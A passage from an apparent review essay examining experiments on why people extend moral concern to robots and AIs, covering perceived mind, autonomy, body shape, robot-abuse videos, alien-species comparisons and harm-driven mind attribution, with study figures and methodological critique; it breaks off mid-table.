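Respondents also considered AIs that they were confident had subjective experience. More agreed than disagreed that such systems should get respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. But support for protecting their welfare was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Both groups were divided on whether to protect these AIs' welfare for their own sake, which is the question of moral standing.

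The perceived-mind account has trouble explaining the comparison to the environment, since a forest presumably feels nothing and the AI in the question is assumed to feel something. An account based on ontological category can explain the comparison more easily, but so can simple fear. In the same survey, 59% of the public thought AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it.

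## Experiments that change a robot's apparent mind, body or role

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns participants to read either that a robot can feel pain or that the same robot cannot. The two groups should contain similar numbers of people who tend to give high ratings and of people who distrust machines. If the first group objects more to hitting the robot, the difference in wording caused it. The survey correlations could not establish causation. The target is a robot in both groups, whereas other experiments change the kind of being and keep its behaviour the same.

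Even when participants are assigned descriptions at random, a description may change more than one belief. A robot described as feeling pain may also seem more like a person or closer to being alive. The experiment would then show that the description increased concern, but not which belief caused the increase.

### Robots that can supposedly feel

In 2019, Nijssen and colleagues studied moral dilemmas in which people could sacrifice robots. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports that people in that study were less willing to sacrifice human-like robots than mechanical ones, and less willing to sacrifice beings whose descriptions included emotions. It also cites a similar experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which people gave more moral consideration to robots that could supposedly feel, but not to robots that could supposedly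 think and reflect. The results for feeling fit the perceived-mind account well. The result for human-like robots is harder to interpret, because people may have inferred feelings from the human-like body or responded to the body itself.

In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) tested whether the way a robot's mind is described affects how people treat it as well as what they condemn. In their first experiment, 193 people read one of two introductions online. One described a robot that gets upset when mistreated and had felt excited and a little nervous about its first experiment. The other described similar abilities as programming and said that the robot had felt neither excited nor nervous. Participants then read about someone mistreating the robot, for instance by insulting it or switching it off after it had asked to stay in sleep mode.

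People who had read that the robot had a mind condemned the mistreatment slightly more, averaging 3.27 on a seven-point scale against 2.96. Both averages are below the midpoint, so condemnation was fairly weak even among those who had read that the robot had a mind. The robot's reaction also had a small effect overall. Condemnation averaged 2.86 when the robot did not react and 3.29 when it protested emotionally, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

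In the second experiment, 67 people read similar introductions and spent ten minutes with Vector, a real robot small enough to hold in one hand. They stroked it, told it that it was bad and shook it upside down. Again, those who had read that Vector had a mind condemned mistreatment more (3.98 versus 3.57 on a five-point scale). The difference is about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary.

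Participants also chose one of four positive reviews, two of them condescending, for public display next to Vector. Those who had read that Vector had a mind were no less likely to choose a condescending one. Oddly, people who chose a condescending review also condemned mistreatment more than those who did not.

The experiment doesn't show that perceived mind affects only what people say and not what they do, because it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If about half of each group chose a condescending review, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Choosing a slightly patronizing review is also much milder than kicking a robot. Keijsers and colleagues suggest that bullying may require a victim who can be humiliated. If so, seeing a mind in a robot could make cruelty seem worse and also give people a reason to be cruel.

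Descriptions can also lose their effect once people meet the robot. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) first showed 77 people online a picture of the small humanoid robot NAO with one of two descriptions. The description that suggested more mind raised perceived mind by 0.76 standard deviations. In a second online experiment, 62 people watched videos of NAO. Those who saw it gesture, look at its partner and vary its phrases perceived 0.82 standard deviations more mind than those who saw a less sociable version.

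The researchers then combined the two manipulations with a real NAO. At Uppsala University, 99 people read one of the descriptions and then solved a puzzle with the robot, which behaved either sociably or not. Neither the description nor the behaviour significantly affected perceived mind or moral concern. Moral concern averaged 5.13 after the high-mind description and 5.12 after the low-mind one.

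This result is consistent with the perceived-mind account, which predicts a change in concern only if perceived mind changes. But it is a reason for caution about online experiments, in which people may know the robot only from a paragraph or a short video. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a real robot offers many other cues, which dilute the effect of any one of them. In the Vector experiment, however, the description still affected condemnation after people had spent ten minutes with a robot, so meeting a robot does not always cancel the effect of what people have read.

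### Sentience and autonomy

A text about a robot's feelings may also lead readers to assume that the robot makes its own decisions. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate feeling from autonomy in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. They invented Corion, an artificial assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. In the autonomous version, it turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. Other participants read that Corion lacked the capacity in question. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

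The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both independently, so some participants read about a Corion that could feel but could not act by itself. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the published F statistics using d ≈ 2√(F/df), where df is the residual degrees of freedom. "Moral treatment" is agreement with statements about robots and AIs, for example that they deserve respect, and "perceived harm" is the belief that they may harm people.

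| Experiment | Participants | Capacity | Perceived mind | Moral treatment | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | 2.14 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | 2.49 | 0.41 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | 1.97 | 0.28 | Not significant |

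Autonomy and sentience both generally increased moral consideration. A second measure, whether fairness applies to robots and AIs, gave similar results, though the effect of autonomy fell just short of significance in experiment 3. Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, although only slightly in the largest one. Sentience did so only in experiment 2, where participants had read nothing about Corion's autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that those participants assumed a feeling machine would also act independently, and that this independence worried them.

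In the table, moral concern does not rise in proportion to perceived mind. In experiment 4, sentience raised perceived mind almost three times as much as autonomy did, but it raised moral treatment only slightly more. Participants in that experiment were least concerned when Corion had neither capacity, but they were not significantly more concerned when it had both than when it had only one.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. The mind scale averages thinking and feeling, which have different roles in the perceived-mind account. The moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, although the story was about Corion. A reader might feel sorry for Corion and still think ordinary chatbots feel nothing, so the effects on concern for Corion itself could be considerably larger.

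### Eleven features at once

Ladak and colleagues compared 11 features of artificial beings using a conjoint experiment, a method common in market research. Their 1,163 US participants each saw 13 pairs of beings and chose which it would be more morally wrong to harm. A short profile described each being's features, such as how cooperatively it behaves and what kind of body it has. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features, and a computer chose the level of each feature at random.

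Because the features vary independently, AIs that express a lot of emotion and AIs that express none have, on average, the same bodies, purposes and degrees of autonomy. A simple subtraction can therefore isolate the effect of expressing emotion. If participants chose the expressive AIs 61% of the time and the unexpressive ones 39% of the time, the effect would be 22 percentage points. The actual figure was very close to that:

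| Feature | Levels compared | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | To a great extent, not at all | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | To a great extent, not at all | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | To a great extent, not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperation | To a great extent, not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | Human-like, none | 15.9 |
| Damage avoidance | To a great extent, not at all | 12.2 |
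| Language | To a great extent, not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | To a great extent, not at all | 10.6 |
| Purpose | Social companionship, three other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |
| Complexity | To a great extent, not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | To a great extent, somewhat | 8.4 |

The order of neighbouring rows is not always reliable. For example, moral judgment and emotion expression did not differ significantly from each other. Intelligence is also not fully comparable with the other rows, because every AI in the experiment had at least some intelligence.

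An account based on experience can explain why emotion expression ranked high. But the 2007 survey of 13 characters counted moral judgment as part of agency, and here it had at least as large an effect as emotion expression. Damage avoidance, which could suggest that the AI feels pain, had only about half as large an effect. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AIs threatening and grant them consideration only if they show good intentions. That would explain why cooperation matters so much. The Corion experiments also suggest that people find some capacities in machines threatening.

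Another explanation is that participants chose AIs with features that made them seem more human. When the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, almost half gave this reason. Acting on moral judgments is arguably more distinctively human than avoiding damage, which insects do. The profiles also described behaviour without making claims about inner life, so an AI could express emotions "to a great extent" without feeling anything. Participants could have inferred feelings, but the experiment did not measure whether they did.

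The body results raise the same problem. A robot-like body added 6.6 points compared with no body, and a human-like body added 15.9, so looking human rather than robotic accounted for 9.3 points. Ladak and colleagues doubt that the human-like body had its effect by suggesting a mind, since the profiles already contained other signs of mind. But each participant saw only seven of the features. On average, 40% of those who read about an AI's body read nothing about its emotional expression, and they could have guessed at it from the body.

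Participants also had to pick one AI from each pair, even if they thought it was fine to smash any machine. The percentages therefore show which AIs attract more concern than others, but not how much concern any of them attracts.

### Social and economic roles

The effect of purpose in the conjoint experiment agrees with a 2018 paper by Wang and Krumhuber, which compared robots that had social functions with robots that had economic ones. In the first study, 151 people in central London read about robots that worked, for example, either as caregivers for lonely people or as salespeople in shops. A control group learned only what the robots could do. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the social robots' capacity for emotion 12.4 points higher than that of the economic robots and 14.3 points higher than that of the robots in the control group. Ratings of capacity for thought did not differ.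 Two further studies, with 50 and 172 participants, also found that a social function increased perceived emotion.

In the final study, 110 participants imagined that an electromagnetic wave was about to hit four robots and that they could shield only three. The robots had high or low social value (support and companionship) or high or low economic value (profit). Participants rated how willing they would be to sacrifice each robot and how much pain and sadness they thought it would feel.

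Participants were least willing to sacrifice the robot with high social value, and they thought it would suffer the most. Across all the ratings, participants were less willing to sacrifice robots that seemed to feel more, with a correlation of −0.33. These results support the perceived-mind account, but comparisons with the other robots fit it less well. Participants were only 0.65 points more willing to sacrifice the robot with high economic value than the one with high social value. They were almost two points more willing to sacrifice the robot with low economic value than the one with high economic value, although they expected the two to suffer about equally.

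Most of the protection in this study therefore seems to have come from the robots' usefulness, and less from their perceived feelings. People can prefer losing a worthless machine to losing a profitable one without thinking that either has moral standing. The social robot's extra 0.65 points could reflect its apparent feelings or concern for the lonely people who would lose its company.

### Robots with different bodies

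Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, varied the robot's body without saying anything about its mind. They randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people repeatedly knocked down a two-legged robot by kicking and pushing it. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot made by Unitree.

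Self-reported anger averaged 3.04 for the spider, more than half a standard deviation below the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12). Participants also rated the spider as significantly less human-like than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other, so anger roughly followed perceived human-likeness. The uncanny valley, the discomfort that nearly human machines can cause, did not weaken concern, as the researchers had wondered if it might. The two-legged robot received the highest ratings for eeriness but made viewers at least as angry as the humanoid did.

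Software that analysed viewers' faces through their webcams gave a different result, registering an average of 0.42 brief expressions of anger per viewer for the two-legged robot, against 0.01 for the spider and 0.06 for the humanoid. Yang and colleagues suggest that a robot between machine and human provokes a stronger reaction because no familiar rule applies to it. That would fit the new ontological category hypothesis. But with averages this low, most viewers can't have shown many such expressions, and a few angry faces could account for much of the difference.

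A bigger problem is that the videos differ in more than the robots' bodies. Kicking a robot and laughing looks like bullying, while pulling off a robot's legs can look like a test, and some viewers did wonder whether the spider would adapt to shorter legs. The two-legged robot also kept getting knocked over, which would matter in itself under the animacy account. A cleaner experiment would have the same person shove all three robots in the same way.

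Some written answers fit the animacy account well. One viewer of the spider video wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." People who say this are apparently reacting to something other than a considered belief that the robot feels. Others were concerned about the attackers, arguing that someone who bullies a robot may well bully people, which makes the abuse wrong without giving the robot any moral standing. The anger scores alone cannot distinguish these viewers from those who were angry on the robot's behalf.

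Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, examined how such reasoning varies with people's moral outlook. They scored participants on how far they put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, and split them into two groups at the median. In both groups, those who watched the spider mostly dismissed moral concerns and treated the robot as property. Among those who watched the other two robots, the group that gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity tended to condemn the attackers as indecent people, and roughly 40% of that group supported some legal protection for robots. The other group reacted more emotionally and more often said robots should be protected only if they become sentient.

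The researchers conclude that a robot's body determines whether people care and that people's moral outlook determines how they reason about it. The claim about the body is too strong, since some viewers felt sorry even for the spider. The claim about moral outlook rests on themes in written answers, because the statistical analysis found no significant interaction between outlook and type of robot. Both the 2025 and 2026 papers report 201 participants with the same average age and the same average anger, so they almost certainly describe the same people, and the 2026 paper doesn't independently confirm the effect on anger. The papers also disagree about the Unitree robot, and the 2025 paper is itself inconsistent, calling it humanoid in the methods but "animal-like" and four-legged in the discussion of the written answers. This makes the 2025 paper's comparisons with animal cruelty hard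 to interpret.

### Whether changing the mind also changes the kind

Participants in all of these experiments knew that the target was artificial. If moral concern depended only on whether the target was human, descriptions of feeling should have made no difference, but they usually did. This counts against the strict category view, whichever other belief the descriptions changed. It does not rule out a more flexible version, in which people see some robots as closer to humans, or to living things, and treat them accordingly.

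The wording of the descriptions makes this a real possibility. In experiments by Keijsers and colleagues, the robot with a mind was described as having "his very own personality", while the other was an "it" that calculated emotional responses. A reader could easily think of the first as a character and the second as an appliance. Before their main experiments, Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 people which capacities they associate with sentience. The answers centred on feelings but also included human-like intelligence and being alive, so for some people "sentient" may partly mean "alive".

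Most of the researchers checked whether their descriptions changed perceived mind, but few checked whether they changed anything else. Keijsers and colleagues confirmed in a pilot study with 51 people that the description raised perceived mind, but the pilot did not measure whether the robot also seemed more human or more alive. Wang and Krumhuber asked about emotion and thought, and Pauketat's team asked about mind, autonomy and sentience. The robot-abuse studies measured human-likeness but not perceived mind.

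Wallkötter and colleagues came closest to a full check. In the experiment with the real NAO, they measured perceived mind and administered the Godspeed questionnaire, which covers human-likeness, animacy, likeability and perceived intelligence. Moral concern correlated 0.41 with perceived mind and 0.60 with the Godspeed score, and the two predictors correlated 0.53 with each other. These correlations imply that, when the other predictor is held constant, concern correlates about 0.13 with perceived mind and 0.50 with the Godspeed score.

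On this evidence, the general impression a robot makes predicts concern much better than perceived mind alone. But the researchers pooled the Godspeed scales into one score, which doesn't show whether people saw the robot as human-like, lively or merely nice. The correlations also have the same weakness as those in the surveys, because the researchers randomly assigned only the descriptions, not how much mind or human-likeness each person saw.

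Varying the rival beliefs separately, rather than adding more questions, would remove that weakness. In the Corion experiments, participants who read only that Corion was sentient also rated it 1.64 standard deviations more autonomous. When the text also stated whether Corion was autonomous, this unintended effect fell to about 0.45. Researchers could control beliefs about life and human-likeness in the same way, for example by telling all participants that a robot is not alive and looks nothing like a person, but only half that it can feel pain.

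## Experiments that change the kind of being and keep behaviour the same

A researcher can describe the same behaviour in two different kinds of being, rather than giving one robot two different minds. One group might read that a child pulls her hand off a hot stove and cries, while another group reads the same thing about a robot. If the first group shows more concern, the difference must come from what participants took the victim to be, or from something they inferred from that, because the behaviour was the same.

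This design can provide the strongest evidence that ontological category matters in its own right, but only if participants see equal minds in the two beings. Researchers can't guarantee this, because they control what participants read or watch but not how they interpret it.

### Babies of flesh and babies of silicon

McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, tested whether people think robots have the same sensations as living things that behave identically. Participants read about Kymoto, a fictional Japanese company that builds robot babies so that teenagers can practise caring for a newborn. The robots are made of steel and silicon, with chips instead of neurons. Even after caring for one for a full day, nobody can tell it from a real baby. It cries when pinched, crinkles its nose when a fly lands there, and turns milk into convincing imitations of urine and faeces.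 Kymoto had previously built equally lifelike robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps.

Participants then considered pairs such as Jane, a two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, a robot that looks like her identical twin. A bee stings them both. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that Jane-R feels pain, and then that Jane does. They answered similar questions about itches, warmth and pressure. Each participant gave 32 ratings, one for each of the four sensations in both versions of four kinds of creature. Of the 100 people recruited online, the analysis included the 81 who answered the comprehension questions correctly.

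Participants attributed sensations to the living things much more readily than to the robots. The published F statistic of 249.36 implies that the average gap between their ratings of living things and robots was √(249.36/81) = 1.75 times the standard deviation of that gap across participants. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about 96% of participants rated the living things higher overall.

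More people attributed feelings to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby. McLaughlin and Rose saw this trend in their graphs but did not test it statistically. They speculate that people see a flytrap's physical makeup as closer to that of humans and animals. If the trend is real, it is a problem for the animacy account, at least as an explanation of perceived feeling, because fewer people attributed feelings to a robot that behaved exactly like a baby than to a living plant.

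A second study, with 170 participants after exclusions, added a short test of whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. McLaughlin and Rose thought reflective people might see less difference between the robots and the living things. Instead, those who passed the test tended to attribute even less feeling to the robots. The evidence for this is weak, because the only statistically significant effect was small and varied with the type of creature, so it is safer to conclude that reflection did not remove the difference.

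McLaughlin and Rose attribute the gap to material composition and structure, which would make it a form of substratism about minds. But Jane-R, unlike Jane, is also manufactured, runs on a battery, never grows and exists to imitate a baby. Anyone who knows that engineers designed her cry to sound real has a reason not to take it as a sign of pain, whatever she is made of.

The philosophical part of the chapter suggests a useful experimental condition. McLaughlin and Rose imagine Art, a baby that grows from a sperm and an egg that scientists have assembled from basic molecules. Art is an artifact but is physically like any other baby. If participants attributed pain to Art but not to Jane-R, artificial origin alone could not explain the difference. McLaughlin and Rose also cite work by Huebner as evidence that people attribute sentience to a cyborg with a silicon and steel body and a normal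 human brain. The material of the brain may therefore matter more than that of the body.

### How category can act through perceived mind

The Kymoto studies did not include a question about whether it would be wrong to hurt Jane-R. Getting from sensations to moral concern requires a further premise. McLaughlin and Rose supply one with the ethical claim that only mental abilities confer moral status, and that material matters only if it affects those abilities. They therefore think that someone who destroyed a robot baby should not be charged with murder, since no mental life would end.

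If ordinary people reason the same way, they would care about Jane but not Jane-R, and category would affect their concern only through perceived mind, the mediation described earlier. The two babies behave identically, so participants must have given the robot a lower mind rating because they knew what kind of thing it was. Even a perfect correlation between perceived mind and concern therefore cannot rule out an effect of category. Kismet's low experience score in the 2007 survey, for instance, may have been partly a response to the word "robot".

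McLaughlin and Rose suspect that quick reactions differ from considered ones. They discuss a model by Arico and colleagues in which eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour automatically dispose people to attribute conscious states. Beliefs about what a robot is made of might then keep people from saying that it feels pain, though they would still say that it has beliefs and intentions. The Kymoto participants read a detailed story with no time pressure, so beliefs about material had ample time to affect their answers. People who see a robot being hurt may respond differently.

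### The same abuse of a human and a robot

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared videos of a human and a robot being abused. The visual-effects company Corridor Digital had filmed an actor as the victim and then replaced him with a digital copy of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The company gave the researchers both versions, in which bullies kick, insult and eventually shoot at the victim. The two victims move in the same way because the robot's movements come from the actor.

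Of the 127 people in the analysis, 59 saw the human and 68 saw the robot. They rated 14 clips of abuse on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). The average rating was 2.40 for the human and 2.53 for the robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant, and Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants thought mistreating a robot was as immoral as abusing a human.

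The data do not justify quite so strong a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated with the standard formula, runs from about −0.11 to 0.37 points, and its upper end is more than half a standard deviation. The researchers had also excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. Including them increased the difference to 0.20 points and brought it closer to significance (p = 0.076). Of the 34 who found it unrealistic, 23 had watched the human version, so the exclusions affected the two groups unequally.

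Any difference in condemnation was modest, whereas the Kymoto participants attributed far less feeling to robots than to living things. This conflicts with the perceived-mind account only if the people watching the video also thought the robot felt much less than the human, since the account should then predict a clear difference in concern. Bartneck and Keijsers asked how much mind participants attributed to the victim, but they do not report how the human and the robot compared.

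Participants may also have been judging the bullies, as some viewers of the robot-abuse videos described earlier did. Each person saw only one kind of victim, so one group may have read "unacceptable" as "unacceptable towards a robot" and the other as "unacceptable towards a man". In the Kymoto studies, each person rated both the robot and its living twin, one after the other, which makes any difference between them hard to overlook.

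In the last two clips, the victim fights back. Participants found this more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), although the movements were again the same. Bartneck and Keijsers argue from this that participants were not simply condemning abuse regardless of who was involved, and that they probably gave similar ratings in the first 14 clips because they saw the robot as human-like. But someone who dislikes all bullying and also thinks machines must never hit people would give the same answers without seeing the robot as human-like.

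The difference also disappeared when the researchers controlled for how abusive the fighting back seemed. This explains little, because calling an act abusive is nearly the same as calling it unacceptable.

The result for fighting back is still good evidence that the kind of being matters, though it concerns what a robot may do rather than what people may do to it. Participants may also have thought that a metal robot's blow was more dangerous. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but don't have a right to self-defence.

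### Aliens and the two sources of moral standing

People already have many beliefs about humans and robots, which makes the two hard to match. They know much less about imaginary aliens, so researchers can specify an alien's capacities more freely. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, took this approach and concluded that ordinary judgments of moral standing depend on two independent cues, experience and agency. By agency they mean the complexity of a being's cognition and lifestyle. Theriault and Young (2014) contrast this conclusion with earlier work that based moral standing almost exclusively on experience.

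If Sytsma and Machery are right, researchers need to match the human and the robot on agency as well as pain. If a researcher tells participants only that the two feel equal pain, they may still imagine that the human has plans, projects and a complicated life, while the robot spends its day in a warehouse. They would then show more concern for the human because they see the human as having more agency, and the researcher might mistake this for favouritism towards humans.

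Researchers can also use imaginary aliens to vary biology without varying behaviour. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues told 652 adults in three experiments about pairs of alien species that were identical except for the features described. In some pairs, the species differed in behaviour, such as whether they could tell apart very similar shades of red. In others, they differed in biology, such as whether their DNA had the same four bases as human DNA. Participants were then told that a fire had trapped a group of each species, and they chose which to save.

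The group with the feature always had ten members. The size of the other group depended on the previous participant's choice: it grew by one if that person had saved the ten and shrank by one if not. Over a long chain of participants, it should settle around the number of aliens that people value as much as the ten. The second experiment, with 212 participants, gave these averages:

| Feature of the ten aliens | Number without it that people valued equally |
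|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart | 16.2 |
| Can link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognize themselves in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Have the same DNA bases as humans | 12.2 |
| Have right and left eyes, not upper and lower ones | 11.1 |
| Have red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Have two hand-like limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hide after stealing food | 9.7 |

Participants valued 10 aliens with human-like DNA about as much as 12 without it, and rated the aliens with it as more conscious. A third, preregistered experiment with 390 people confirmed both effects. Biology therefore affected moral concern when behaviour was the same, although the most valued behavioural feature had a considerably larger effect.

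Perceived consciousness may explain why some participants saved the aliens with human-like DNA. These participants rated those aliens as more conscious than the others, while participants who saved the others saw no difference. But Mazor and colleagues found no evidence of mediation in a separate preregistered test. They note that people who let the aliens with human-like DNA die may have denied any difference in consciousness to justify their choice.

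They also suggest that people's preference for human-like biology may set a "hard boundary" on the moral status they would give artificial intelligences. But valuing ten aliens as much as 12 others is a mild preference, and all of these aliens were living beings. Being made of silicon may well reduce people's moral concern more than having unfamiliar DNA does, but comparisons between aliens cannot measure how much more.

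### Humans before equally capable animals

The best evidence that adults favour their own kind concerns animals. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran six studies in which 2,217 participants considered dilemmas about two individuals who urgently needed help. Some dilemmas set cognitively impaired humans against chimpanzees, including chimpanzees with advanced mental capacities. Others used extraterrestrials so that the researchers could vary what was typical of a whole species. Most participants put humans first even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. Caviola and colleagues conclude that species membership itself is the main reason people put humans before animals.

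Other things being equal, participants still gave more weight to individuals with higher mental capacities, and they considered those capacities more important for animals than for humans. If the same is true of robots, each extra capacity would raise a robot's moral weight more than a human's, so category should make less difference when both have advanced minds than when both have simple ones.

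The findings may not carry over to robots, which are neither alive nor the product of evolution. People might value robots less than equally capable animals for those reasons, or feel closer to a robot that speaks their language than to a chimpanzee.

Rescue dilemmas also show which individual people value more, but not by how much. Someone who values a chimpanzee at 99% of a human should save the human every time in a choice between one of each. Varying the group sizes, as in the alien experiments, would show how small that preference is.

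People can put humans first without believing that humans have higher moral standing. Many of Caviola and colleagues' participants thought that all individuals, including animals, should put their own species first. Someone with this view may save a human over a chimpanzee out of loyalty, and expect a chimpanzee to save the chimpanzee. Others tended to see humans as more valuable in an absolute sense. Researchers could adapt the study by asking whether a robot should save a human or another robot. If participants say that it should save the human, loyalty to one's own kind cannot be the whole explanation, though they may also think that robots exist to serve people.

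### When participants do not believe the description

Defenders of the perceived-mind account can reply that equal descriptions do not guarantee equal perceived minds. A participant may read that a robot suffers exactly as a human does and doubt it. In an invented example, participants are certain that the human feels pain but only 60% sure that the robot does. If their concern is ten times the probability of pain, the human gets 10 points and the robot gets 6. Participants have applied the same rule to both, even though the difference looks like a penalty for being a robot.

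Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier arguments about animals, people may reject the claim that an animal and an impaired human have equivalent mental capacities, or may assume that the human can suffer more. Describing the animal as mentally superior allows for some disbelief, because a reader who partly doubts the description may still see the animal as the human's equal. People still favoured humans under this description, which makes disbelief a less convincing explanation. It does not rule out disbelief, because a more intelligent chimpanzee does not necessarily suffer more.

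Participants may be even more sceptical about machines. In the first Kymoto study, 22% did not think the story was possible, although it described only the robots' construction and behaviour and never claimed that they felt anything. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, support for protecting AIs was far below support for protecting animals, even though respondents were asked to assume that the AIs had subjective experience. Respondents could accept that assumption and still doubt that an AI suffers as a dog does, so the gap does not necessarily show unequal concern for equal minds.

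People can also doubt that a robot is mindless even when told that it is. *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Kagan in which a robot begs someone not to dissect her child. Kagan specifies that neither robot is sentient and has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong. Kriegel objects that the story contains experiential terms such as "desperately" and "angry". Readers moved by those words may be attributing minds to the robots despite Kagan's stipulation.

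A manipulation check could show whether participants thought the two beings had equal minds. After reading the descriptions, participants would rate the experience and agency of both beings, using questions about pain, fear, planning and memory that do not depend on having a living body. The robot's ratings need to be compared with the human's, because a description can raise the robot's ratings without making them equal. In the Corion experiments, for example, the description clearly raised the assistant's ratings, but without a human for comparison we cannot tell whether readers believed in its feelings as firmly as in a person's. It would also be better to ask different people the mind questions and the moral questions, as the 2007 survey mostly did.

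If the ratings differ, the researcher can strengthen the robot's description until the averages match, perhaps adjusting it from one participant to the next, as Mazor and colleagues adjusted the size of the groups. Excluding everyone who doubts that the robot has a mind would be simpler but less reliable, because those who remain may have liked robots more from the start.

If participants give the human and the robot equal mind ratings on average but still show more concern for the human, perceived mind cannot easily explain the difference. Matching the averages also removes the problem of noisy mind ratings in the earlier mediation example. Correcting the slope between perceived mind and concern changes nothing here, because the slope is multiplied by the difference in perceived mind, which is zero.

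A participant who rates a robot's pain 8 out of 10 may mean that it feels a lot of pain for a robot. Researchers could therefore also ask participants which of the two beings feels more pain, or whether they feel the same amount.

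## Experiments in which harm changes the mind people see

Matching a robot and a human on perceived mind works only if the moral question doesn't change how much mind people see in them. But reading that a man stabbed a robot may lead someone to decide that the robot can feel pain. Researchers test this by giving all participants the same description of a being, telling only some of them that someone harmed it, and then asking everyone about its mind.

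### How a wrong can supply a victim

Gray and colleagues argue that people who see one half of the moral template, the agent or the patient, tend to fill in the other. They call this dyadic completion. For example, a farmer whose animals keep dying sees patients but no agent, and may start to suspect that a neighbour has cursed the animals.

When people judge that it was wrong to harm a robot, they can come to see the robot as able to suffer. Suppose someone reads that a technician slashed a robot's sensors out of spite. She recognizes the spite and judges the act wrong. Because she expects a wrong act to have a victim who suffers, and the robot is the only candidate in the story, she credits it with the capacity to feel pain, even if she had not previously thought it could feel anything. She may then also find it easier to believe that the robot is afraid, or even that it remembers and plans.

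Research on dehumanization, the denial of human qualities to others, suggests that people often see less mind in victims, which can make the harm easier to justify. Similarly, people who had eaten beef jerky saw less mind in cows. Robots already seem less than human, so on this view people should see less mind in a robot when someone harms it.

### Ann, George and Sharon

In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported five experiments on whether harm changes how much mind people see in a victim. In four of them, the victim was a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse, and people attributed more mind to the victim after intentional harm.

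Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes stories about Ann, a vegetative patient who could not feel pain and would not recover, and George, a "highly complex social robot". In one version of Ann's story, her nurse looked after her properly. In the other, the nurse unplugged her food supply every night, hoping she would starve, because a relative named in Ann's will had promised the nurse money. Readers of the second version attributed more mind to Ann, although they had read that she could not feel pain. Readers also attributed more mind to George if his caretaker routinely stabbed his sensors with a scalpel. According to PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013), the additional mind included capacities for hunger, self-control and planning as well as pain.

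The fifth experiment found the opposite effect for Sharon, a fully conscious adult. People who read that her boss physically abused her rated her as less able to feel pain than did people who read that he behaved normally. Ward and colleagues conclude that people see more mind in a victim who has little or none to begin with, but less in a victim who has a full mind. A ceiling on the rating scale could explain why Sharon's ratings didn't rise, but not why they fell.

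Readers may also have inferred from the story about George, without any moral template, that the robot could feel pain. People rarely torment something that cannot feel, so a caretaker who keeps stabbing a robot's sensors gives readers some reason to think that it can. Ward and colleagues found that unintentional harm did not have the same effect, but this fits both explanations, because an accident involves no wrongdoer and also gives readers no evidence of what the caretaker believes.

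People who witness mistreatment can respond in a similar way. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), participants thought a robot was more capable of emotion after it was mistreated. Their ratings of its reliability did not change significantly, so they were not rating the robot more favourably in every respect.

### A wound and a wrongdoer

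If people supply a mind to complete a moral story, the wrongdoer's intention should matter more than the injury. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, varied the two separately. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated picture of a human or robotic face, with or without a burn on its right side. A hand pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. Participants then rated the face's capacity for pain and the rest of its mind, mostly feelings, from 1 to 7:

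| Face | Hand holds | Pain, no burn | Pain, burn | Mind, no burn | Mind, burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Taser | 2.19 | 2.77 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| Robot | Flower | 1.93 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.42 |
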